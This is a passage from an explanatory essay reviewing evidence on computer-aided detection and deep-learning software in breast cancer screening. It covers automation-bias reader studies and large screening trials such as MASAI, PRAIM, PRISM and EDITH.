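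Radiologists seem to find these odds hard to judge. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), Branch, Williams and colleagues told 28 radiologists, three of them mammography specialists, the cancer rate in a group of women and the accuracy of an imaginary CAD system. Without seeing any mammograms, the radiologists then estimated the chance that a woman had cancer after the system called her mammogram positive or negative. In some trials, five women in 1,000 had cancer, and the system flagged 95% of women with cancer and 75% of those without, so a positive result meant a 0.6% chance of cancer. Across all trials, the estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. If radiologists believed such estimates at work, they would recall most women with a prompt. They do not, so the test probably measured skill with abstract probabilities more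 than the way radiologists use CAD.

### Prompts on cancers the radiologist had already found

A second reader, human or machine, helps only by catching what the first one misses. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, tested whether ImageChecker did this. They reanalysed the British study by Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in which 50 film readers each read mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, with and without the software. They called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers had missed it unaided.

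Unaided readers found about 90% of the 45 easier cancers, and ImageChecker marked about four in five of them. It marked only about one in four of the 15 difficult ones. So most correct prompts fell on cancers that most readers would have found anyway, and the software usually missed the ones that readers most needed help finding.

This overlap limits what CAD can add even if radiologists respond perfectly to every prompt. CAD can still help when radiologists overlook easy cancers through lapses of attention. Such lapses probably account for many of the missed cancers in Warren Burhenne and colleagues' study, most of which the software marked. The 60 British cancers were a deliberate mix of easy and hard cases, so the share of cancers that CAD could help radiologists catch in ordinary screening may differ.

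### When the software marks nothing

CAD could also do harm if radiologists take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing is wrong. Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle tested this with 19 radiologists, who read 341 mammograms once with CAD and once without, six months apart. Of the women, 114 had a cancer diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, 113 had one diagnosed in the year after that, and 114 stayed free of cancer. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported the results in December 2006.

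| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Visible lesion that the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Visible lesion that the software did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

Prompts hardly changed how radiologists read marked lesions, most of which they found without help. When the software left a visible lesion unmarked, radiologists became less likely to act on it. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year. Taplin suggested that radiologists may have believed the software over their own reading, and said the results showed that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

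Radiologists have some reason to rely on the absence of prompts. In the British test sets, ImageChecker placed no prompts on between 23% and 41% of healthy women's mammograms, and on perhaps one in ten of the mammograms with cancer. Suppose the shares are 30% and 10%, and five of 1,000 women have cancer. The 299 women without prompts would have a cancer rate of 1.7 per 1,000, two thirds below the usual 5 per 1,000. The rate among the other 701 would be 6.4 per 1,000, only slightly above usual. But a radiologist who looks less carefully at mammograms without prompts will miss more of the cancers that the software missed.

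Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied such cases in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They chose 60 mammograms, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancer cases on which ImageChecker had failed. Twenty readers saw the films with the software's output. When these readers found surprisingly few cancers, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the output.

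| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, at least one prompt | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 94% | 88% |

The gap of 25 percentage points for cancers without prompts probably overstates the effect of missing prompts. The two groups contained different readers, whom the researchers had not assigned at random. Readers with CAD also did worse on correctly marked cancers, which missing prompts cannot explain, and cleared more healthy women, so they may have been less ready to recall anyone. Subtracting the nine-point gap on marked cancers leaves about 16 points. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, and excluding them reduces the remainder to about 12.

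Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways missing prompts could mislead readers. A reader may stop searching too soon, or may notice an abnormality but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The readers did not seem to notice how badly the software performed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five thought its prompts were more useful than in the earlier British study, because fewer of them were distracting.

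### Did CAD hurt the best readers?

In their 2013 reanalysis, Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that CAD helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. They scored each reader's unaided work by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. With CAD, the 44 lower-scoring readers' sensitivity for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points. The six highest-scoring readers' sensitivity for the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

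The second result is weak evidence because it comes from six people reading 15 cancers, and the researchers set the dividing lines after looking at the data. Luck could also explain much of it. The top six found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 29% for everyone else, but with CAD they found only about 26%. People selected for a high score tend to score lower the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to matter, because a reader's overall score was only weakly related to sensitivity. That only partly addresses the problem, since the six had done better than the others on these same cancers without CAD.

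The original British study found no sign that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014) also does not support a simple rule about which readers benefit. In its test on masses, three specialists with at least ten years' experience gained about seven percentage points of sensitivity with CAD, while four with less experience lost about seven. Each change was roughly one mass per reader.

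### Wrong advice from newer systems

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over one's own evidence. Psychologists first described it in aviation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it with advice more direct than a CAD prompt. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

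| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects, and even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not after bad advice. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and few clinics would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. A wrong category also does not always result in a wrong decision. Rating a normal mammogram as benign (category 2) instead of negative (category 1) counts as an error on this measure, but neither rating leads to a recall.

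In a 2025 experiment with brain scans, false AI findings swayed less experienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI findings. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, and this part of the experiment tested only false alarms. An expert can check a false alarm by looking at the marked place, but has no such place to check when a prompt is missing.

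Wrong advice may affect readers' management decisions more than their interpretation of the images. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes received a wrong estimate of a patient's cancer risk. Their BI-RADS ratings did not get significantly worse, but their management decisions did. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. This resembles the second of Alberdi and colleagues' suggestions, in which a reader notices an abnormality but defers to the software's output. If this is common, requiring radiologists to search the films first would not be enough.

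*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, cites the mammography experiment but also describes the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject a machine's information. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false CAD prompts has good reason to develop this aversion, so results from a system that readers had just learned to trust may not apply to CAD.

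### Looking at the prompts first

As Fenton suggested, radiologists in daily practice may not always have followed the instruction to read the films before looking at the prompts. A radiologist who looks at the prompts first can save time by searching the rest of the image less thoroughly, in which case CAD replaces part of the first reading instead of adding a second one.

The evidence that radiologists searched less when they had prompts is indirect. Checking prompts after a full reading should take extra time, but readers in the 2014 study of specialists and trainees were faster with CAD. One group's average time for a set of images fell from 127 to 104 minutes. They may have searched less, or they may have become more practised if they read with CAD second. No registry recorded whether radiologists finished their own reading before checking the prompts.

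The explanation fits the contrast between the registry studies and sequential studies such as Plano. Sequential studies enforce the prescribed order of reading, so a missing prompt is unlikely to cause harm. Their favourable results could therefore be real but limited to clinics that follow that order. They could also reflect careless first readings, a bias Nishikawa pointed out in 2000.

Instructions alone may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on prompts. According to ImageChecker's label, as quoted by Povyakalo and colleagues, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" with proper use. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at the prompts, but they still appear to have relied on the software. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD did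 not reduce over-reliance in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions did in the second. The second result is encouraging, although the effect of a warning given at the start of an experiment may fade over years of daily use.

### Calcifications and DCIS

CAD was better at marking calcifications than masses, which may explain why the registry studies found more DCIS with CAD but no more invasive cancer. DCIS usually shows up on a mammogram as calcifications, while invasive cancers more often appear as masses or distorted tissue. On the screening films in MammoReader's review, the software marked 92% of calcification clusters and 79% of other lesions. The gap was wider in the 2003 experiment on interval cancers, where CAD marked both calcification clusters but only 16 of 41 masses and other opacities.

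Calcification prompts were also less often false. MammoReader placed 0.12 false calcification prompts on each image from a healthy woman, compared with 0.71 false mass prompts. This advantage is smaller than it appears because fewer cancers show as calcifications. If one of the five cancers among 1,000 women shows as calcifications and the other four as masses, there are about 480 false calcification prompts for that one cancer and about 700 false mass prompts for each of the other four. Radiologists would still have some reason to take a calcification prompt more seriously.

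In the 2015 registry study, Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists detected more DCIS with CAD, but their sensitivity for it was no higher (93.2% with CAD and 94.3% without). This is probably because DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so a case the radiologist misses is unlikely to be diagnosed within the year of follow-up and counted as a missed cancer. Measured sensitivity for DCIS is therefore high for all radiologists, and detecting more of it hardly changes the figure.

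The software's bias toward calcifications explains the additional DCIS better than it explains the lack of additional invasive cancers. Software that marks 79% of other lesions should have led radiologists to some additional masses, unless they dismissed those prompts or had already found the masses themselves.

### The radiologists who were not influenced

Elodia Cole of the Medical University of South Carolina and colleagues found that radiologists showed almost no response to CAD in a 2014 reader study, which used images from a large trial of digital mammography. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports that CAD had no significant effect on radiologists' performance and did not change their diagnostic decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *CAD has little effect on radiologists' diagnoses* reports that they rarely changed their diagnoses. Cole and colleagues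 noted that few readers became more sensitive, even though their unaided readings left "room for improvement."

This is good evidence that some radiologists learn to disregard prompts, and it counts against the idea that CAD commonly misleads them. It is hard to reconcile with Taplin's results, and even harder with the 2003 experiment in which all 19 radiologists recalled more women. The studies used different software, films and readers, and readers who had used CAD for years may have treated its prompts differently from new users.

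An average effect of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. The British study found no overall change, but Alberdi and colleagues found that the same reader made different decisions about the same mammogram with and without CAD in about 28% of cases. With CAD, readers moved closer to a correct "no recall" for healthy women about whom they had been unsure. Some of that 28% is ordinary inconsistency, but we can't tell how much because nobody read the films twice without CAD.

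CAD may also have found some cancers a year earlier, a benefit the studies could not detect, as Nishikawa and Levman argued. The 2011 and 2013 studies had conflicting results on cancer stage, so a small benefit of this kind remains possible, though it would have to be well below what the manufacturers claimed.

### Which explanations fit the registry results

Useful prompts were scarce and overlapped with cancers that radiologists already find, which largely explains why invasive cancer detection stayed flat. Both problems follow from measured properties of the software, so this explanation does not assume that radiologists were careless or misplaced their trust. The software's bias toward calcifications is consistent with the rise in DCIS, which appeared in all four registry and Medicare studies.

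Missing prompts could account for the rest, even if their effect is small. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 80 of the cancers. At the rates in Taplin's experiment, radiologists using the software would detect 0.3 more of the 80 marked cancers and 1.5 fewer of the 20 unmarked ones than they would without it. Sensitivity would fall by about one percentage point, which is well within the range consistent with the 2015 study. The same study's finding that radiologists were less sensitive with CAD than without it fits this explanation, but it is based on few cancers. Harm from missing prompts is therefore plausible in ordinary practice, though only experiments have shown it directly.

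None of this explains why recalls rose so much in the 2007 study and not at all in the 2015 one. Widespread misuse of the prompts and particular harm to the best readers are still conjectures. The large effects in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are well established for that setting, but the software there appeared to give a verdict, while CAD only marked places on the image. Those effects are therefore more relevant to the deep-learning mammography software that replaced CAD and scores the whole examination.

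## Trials of deep-learning mammography software, 2019 to 2026

Deep-learning mammography software scores each mammogram by how likely it is to show cancer. Screening programmes can use the score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, which they could not do with CAD's prompts. The evidence is much better than it was for CAD. In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists using the software found more cancers with 44% less reading and no more false positives, and interval cancers did not increase. It is still unclear how many of the extra cancers would ever have caused harm. Nearly all the good evidence comes from countries where two radiologists read each mammogram.

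### A score for the whole examination

Vara MG, a German product, is an example of how engineers build such software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe neural networks trained and checked on more than 2 million mammogram images. Each image was labelled normal, benign or malignant based on radiologists' reports and biopsies, and later screens confirmed the normal ones. Radiologists had also outlined findings on more than 200,000 images. The networks learn from these examples which patterns go with cancer. The software combines the scores of a woman's images, including any earlier ones the clinic has, into one number between 0 and 1.

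Programmes have tried four ways of using such a score:

- sorting, in which one radiologist reads low-scoring examinations and two read high-scoring ones;
- replacing the second of two readers with the software;
- adding the software as a third reader;
- a "safety net", which warns a radiologist only after he or she has judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal.

Vara's safety net avoids CAD's problem of rare useful prompts among thousands of false ones. In German clinics, it showed its warning 2,233 times among 260,739 women, and 204 of these warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, about one in 11, compared with one in 430 for MammoReader's prompts. Eisemann and colleagues state that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is probably too strong because each woman had a second reader who might have flagged some of them.

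### The Swedish trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested the use of AI to sort screening examinations. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had ordinary double reading. For the other half, a Dutch product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with cut-offs meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.

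| Score | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | One radiologist |
| 10 | Two radiologists |
| Highest 1% or so | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. Those who disagreed or were unsure could send a case to a consensus meeting. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read. A cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the trial, whereas R2 itself had run the studies behind ImageChecker's approval.

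The results below come from that paper and a later one, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for two years.

| | With the software | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
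| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and recalled 83 more women. In Plano, only about one in 19 of the additional recalls after CAD prompts had found a cancer.

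The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. The trial's designers did want the score to influence radiologists, however. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. This design deliberately uses the same tendency to be swayed by software that seems to have harmed readings with CAD, and it works only if few cancers get low scores.

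The gain in cancer detection seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, among whom radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it. For the gain to reach 29% overall, detection among the last 26,000 women must have been about 60% higher with the software. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. The last group included only about 150 cancers, so chance could also explain the increase.

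Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with the software than without it (31 compared with 40), although the difference could be due to chance. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. False positives were more common with the software among women aged 60 and over.

### Interval cancers

Finding harmless abnormalities can raise a tool's detection rate but cannot lower the interval cancer rate. Most women with an interval cancer discover it through a symptom, such as a lump. These cancers are also more aggressive than those found at screening, with higher mortality and more invasive treatment, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Preventing an interval cancer is therefore more likely to help a woman than raising the detection count by one.

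Hernström and colleagues had made the interval cancer rate the trial's primary outcome and based the trial's size on it. Because a single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, the trial had to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with the software. It narrowly met this requirement, as the rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is good evidence that removing nearly half the readings did no serious harm, but it does not establish that the software prevents interval cancers.

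Women screened with the software had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the faster-growing non-luminal A types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but either could be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but about two thirds of that gain could have appeared even if no woman had benefited. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. If the software had prevented no interval cancers, and all 76 additional cancers it helped find were harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

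### How many of the additional cancers mattered?

The software group had 420 known cancers, counting detected and interval cancers, and the double-reading group had about 355. Randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, so about 65 women in the double-reading group probably had a cancer that was still undiagnosed after two years, though chance means the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 120. Radiologists might find these cancers at the next screen, in which case the software brought the diagnosis of such cancers forward by about two years. Or they might never cause symptoms or harm, in which case diagnosing such cancers was overdiagnosis.

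The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in cancers of 11 to 20 mm. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with the software and six without it. None of the 21 additional cases of DCIS were low-grade, and 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. This is a better result than CAD's, since the registry studies had found more DCIS but no more invasive cancer. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, where one would expect overdiagnosis.

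An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, says the results suggest a real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. I think that is more confident than the data allow. The next screening round would be a fairer test. Radiologists should find about 65 fewer cancers among the women in that group if the software had led to earlier diagnoses, but there would be no such drop if the cancers were harmless.

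An effect on deaths is even harder to measure. If a fifth of women with an interval cancer died of it, and earlier detection would have saved all of them, 11 fewer interval cancers would mean about two fewer deaths among 53,000 women. A trial of this size could not detect that difference, so any claim that the software saves lives has to be based on the kinds of cancer it helps radiologists find.

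### 460,000 women in Germany

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times the size of MASAI but was not randomized. It covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Germany, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer for each examination. An examination counted in the software group if at least one of them used the viewer. The viewer tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and applied its safety net to the most suspicious 1.5%.

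| | With the software | Without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to 21.3%) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (29.6% to 116.8%) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

These figures come from a statistical model, which was necessary because of how radiologists chose which examinations to read in Vara's viewer. They could see the normal tag in the list of examinations before opening any. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched for practical reasons, such as a zoom function that Vara's viewer lacked at first and the difficulty of showing notes from different viewers at a consensus conference.

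A made-up example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose the software has no effect, and 10,000 women include 60 with cancer, all among the 4,000 whose examinations lack the normal tag. If radiologists use the viewer for the 6,000 tagged examinations and half of the others, the software group has 30 cancers among 8,000 women, or 3.8 per 1,000. The other group has 30 among 2,000, or 15 per 1,000. The software would appear to reduce cancer detection by three quarters.

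The actual imbalance was smaller, with 59.4% of examinations tagged normal in the software group and 53.3% in the other. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving the most weight to examinations that, based on the tag and the radiologists who read them, were about equally likely to end up in either group.

The correction changed the results a great deal. Before it, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without, a gain of 8%, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The finding that recalls did not rise therefore depends entirely on the correction. The uncorrected differences were larger among examinations without a normal tag, with 25% more cancers found and 31% more recalls. The correction attributes the additional recalls to the radiologists who used the software most, not to the software itself. That is plausible, since recall habits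 vary widely, but a randomised trial would have made this inference unnecessary.

Eisemann and colleagues tested their method by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the software. They found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero that an unbiased method should give, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias half the size of the reported gain remains possible. The tag also divides examinations only into normal and not normal. If radiologists sorted the 40% not tagged normal by how suspicious the images looked, the correction would not account for this. At least one of the study's authors worked for Vara.

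If the estimates are right, about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 was DCIS, which looks more like the CAD registry studies than like MASAI. High-grade invasive cancers were 29% less common with the software. Better detection cannot explain that drop, so it probably reflects chance or a remaining difference between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the concern about overdiagnosis and plan to count interval cancers and cancers found in the next screening round after two to three years.

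PRAIM also provides some evidence on whether a radiologist needs to read the examinations with the lowest scores. Radiologists using the software sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women. Twenty had cancer, or about one recall in 95. In a calculation where the software alone cleared every tagged examination, recalls would have fallen by 15% and radiologists would have found 16.7% more cancers than without the software. But the 20 women with cancer would have received negative results that no human had checked.

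### ScreenTrustCAD and smaller studies

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the software as a replacement for the second reader. It included 55,581 women and used a paired design like CADET II's. Every mammogram was read by the software and by two radiologists, who could not see the software's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Examinations the software scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

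Eisemann and colleagues reported that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women (3% to 6%). The increase amounted to only 11 cancers, about half of them in situ. Two radiologists plus the software also did better than two radiologists alone.

The radiologists in the study read the mammograms without seeing the software's result, so it could not mislead them. They also knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram, and a radiologist paired only with software might read differently. The study therefore measured how well the software complements a radiologist in ideal conditions, while MASAI measured how radiologists behave when they work with it.

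Hernström and colleagues describe two smaller studies. In a Hungarian study of 15,953 women, adding the software to ordinary double reading raised detection by about as much as in ScreenTrustCAD. Researchers in Spain compared software-assisted double reading with ordinary double reading of similar women's scans in earlier years. On mammograms alone, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. Half of the 11,998 women in the Spanish study had a different kind of scan, so the rise in detection amounts to only about 15 cancers.

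The gains range from 4% to over 40%, and how radiologists use the software may matter as much as the software itself. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better than ScreenTrustCAD because radiologists had the scores and marks while reading. But the products also differed, and the smaller studies' estimates are imprecise.

Another randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses the software's score after a negative mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial invited women whose scores were in the top 6.9% and offered an MRI scan to a random half of those who agreed to take part. The trial's primary outcome is advanced cancer within 27 months, including interval cancers. This is closer to patient benefit than detection is, though the trial tests the software and the MRI scan together.

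### Would it work in the United States?

American clinics need to know whether software helps a radiologist who reads alone. MASAI had no group in which one radiologist read without the software, and CADET II had no such group for CAD. The indirect argument is stronger for MASAI, because its software group did better than two readers, while the CAD group in CADET II only matched them. If two readers do at least as well as one, the software should help a single reader too. But in MASAI's software group, two radiologists read the 7% of examinations with the highest scores, which probably included most of the cancers, so the trial does not show how a radiologist reading alone would have done with those examinations.

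Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial made about 1.15 readings per examination with the software, compared with about 2.1 without it. American radiologists already make only one, so adopting the Swedish sorting rule would increase their reading workload.

Recall rates differ even more. Swedish radiologists in the double-reading group recalled 1.9% of women, while the American registries recorded 10.3%. Because American radiologists recall so many more women, they probably already catch some of the cancers that the software added in Sweden, so there may be fewer left to find. They also have many more false alarms to eliminate. If they trusted the software's low scores enough to recall fewer of the women who received them, the largest benefit could be higher specificity. MASAI did not improve specificity because it was already 98.5%.

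American clinics commonly use tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin slices, while MASAI used ordinary two-dimensional mammograms from a single manufacturer's machines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues that applied the software to 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. The area under its ROC curve was 0.93. A sorting rule based on its scores would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found. The software evidently works on such images, but radiologists did not use it in the study.

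Joann Elmore, who worked on the 2007 registry study of CAD, raised most of these differences in a comment on cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. She added that American radiologists usually see the AI report before they look at the mammogram, which may change how they search it. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score first but the marks last. The American reading order is therefore closer to the one that may have undermined CAD, and MASAI's results do not show that it is safe.

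### PRISM

Elmore co-leads PRISM, a randomised trial of whether AI helps American radiologists read screening mammograms. The trial has $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast*. Radiologists at six research sites will read about 400,000 tomosynthesis examinations, some with Transpara and some without, and the researchers will compare cancer detection and recalls, according to DecenTrialz's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. The trial began in October 2025 and should end in March 2030.

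In PRISM, an automated system assigns each examination to be read with or without the software within minutes of the X-ray. Radiologists learn the assignment only when they open the images, and they cannot add the software to an examination assigned to the other group, according to Veeva's *Impact of artificial intelligence on breast cancer screening*. They therefore cannot choose which cases are read with the software, a choice that complicated PRAIM. The software's findings appear as soon as the radiologist opens the examination, so PRISM will test the order of reading that worries Elmore, in which the radiologist sees the findings from the start. The researchers will also survey radiologists on how far they trust the software and whether they rely on it too much or too little, UCLA Health reports.

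No one ran a trial like PRISM while American clinics were adopting CAD. If PRISM's 400,000 examinations are split evenly between two groups and about five women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, the trial could distinguish a relative difference of about 9% in detection from chance variation. It may be less informative about how always having the software affects radiologists, because those in the trial regularly read without it.

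### Use and price in American clinics

American clinics can already buy the software because the FDA has cleared several products. The number that use it is hard to establish, partly because Medicare dropped its separate billing codes for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2017, so claims no longer show whether software was used to read the images.

The financial incentive is also weaker than it was for CAD. Without a separate insurance payment, a clinic has to absorb the cost, save money elsewhere or charge women directly. The same applies to software that measures breast density, which adds costs that insurers do not pay for separately, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*. Charging women would create a problem that CAD did not have, because they would have to decide whether the software was worth paying for before PRISM had measured its benefit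 in American clinics.

DenseBreast-info, an American education site for patients and doctors, says AI finds an average of 1.0 to 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 mammograms, generally without more false positives. PRAIM and MASAI found similar gains, but both studied double-reading programmes. American radiologists find 5.3 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so the same gain would increase their detection rate by about a fifth to a quarter. Early published estimates for CAD were similar.

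### Testing before adoption in Britain

Britain is testing the software at scale before deciding whether to adopt it. The Cancer Letter reported on 4 December, in *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), that the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) had begun recruiting. The first site is in Cambridgeshire. Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that nearly 700,000 women will take part at 30 sites, with £10 million of public funding. The National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the present system. Fiona Gilbert, who ran CADET II, is one of the trial's leaders.

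ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's registry entry, sets out three arms of equal size:

| Arm | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two NHS readers |
| Replacement | One NHS reader, then the software in place of the second |
| Sorting | The software first, then one reader if the score is low and two if it is high |

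When readers disagree about whether to recall someone, a third expert or a panel decides. In the sorting arm, examinations with a very high score always go to that expert or panel.

EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days, so every woman screened at a site on the same day is in the same arm unless she opts out. Each site is also randomly assigned one of several approved products. This should show whether results depend on the product, which MASAI could not show because it tested only one. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the products' accuracy on the same stored mammograms.

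The two primary outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will count a gain in detection as meaningful if it reaches one additional cancer per 1,000 women, a threshold based on MASAI. Recalls may rise by no more than two per 1,000, a limit the researchers set with patient representatives. With about 220,000 women in each arm, a difference of one cancer per 1,000 should be well beyond what chance would produce. Secondary outcomes include the size, type and grade of the cancers, workload, costs, and results by age, ethnicity, income and breast density.

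The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says the trial also has a short introductory phase at each site, when two people still read every mammogram and can get used to the software's results. Supporters of CAD had complained that the registry studies included radiologists who were still learning. The sheet warns women that the software may lead to more recalls.

The main analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis will follow when women have had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. A health service short of radiologists will be under pressure to act on the first results, which could look good even if many of the additional cancers found were harmless. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not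 meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

EDITH's second set of results would be worth waiting for. The trial is about six times the size of MASAI, and women in Britain go three years between screens, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. If the true reduction in interval cancers is near the 12% seen in Sweden, EDITH has a fair chance of confirming it. The second screen should also show whether women in the AI arms have fewer cancers left to find.

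## Sepsis alerts and colonoscopy software

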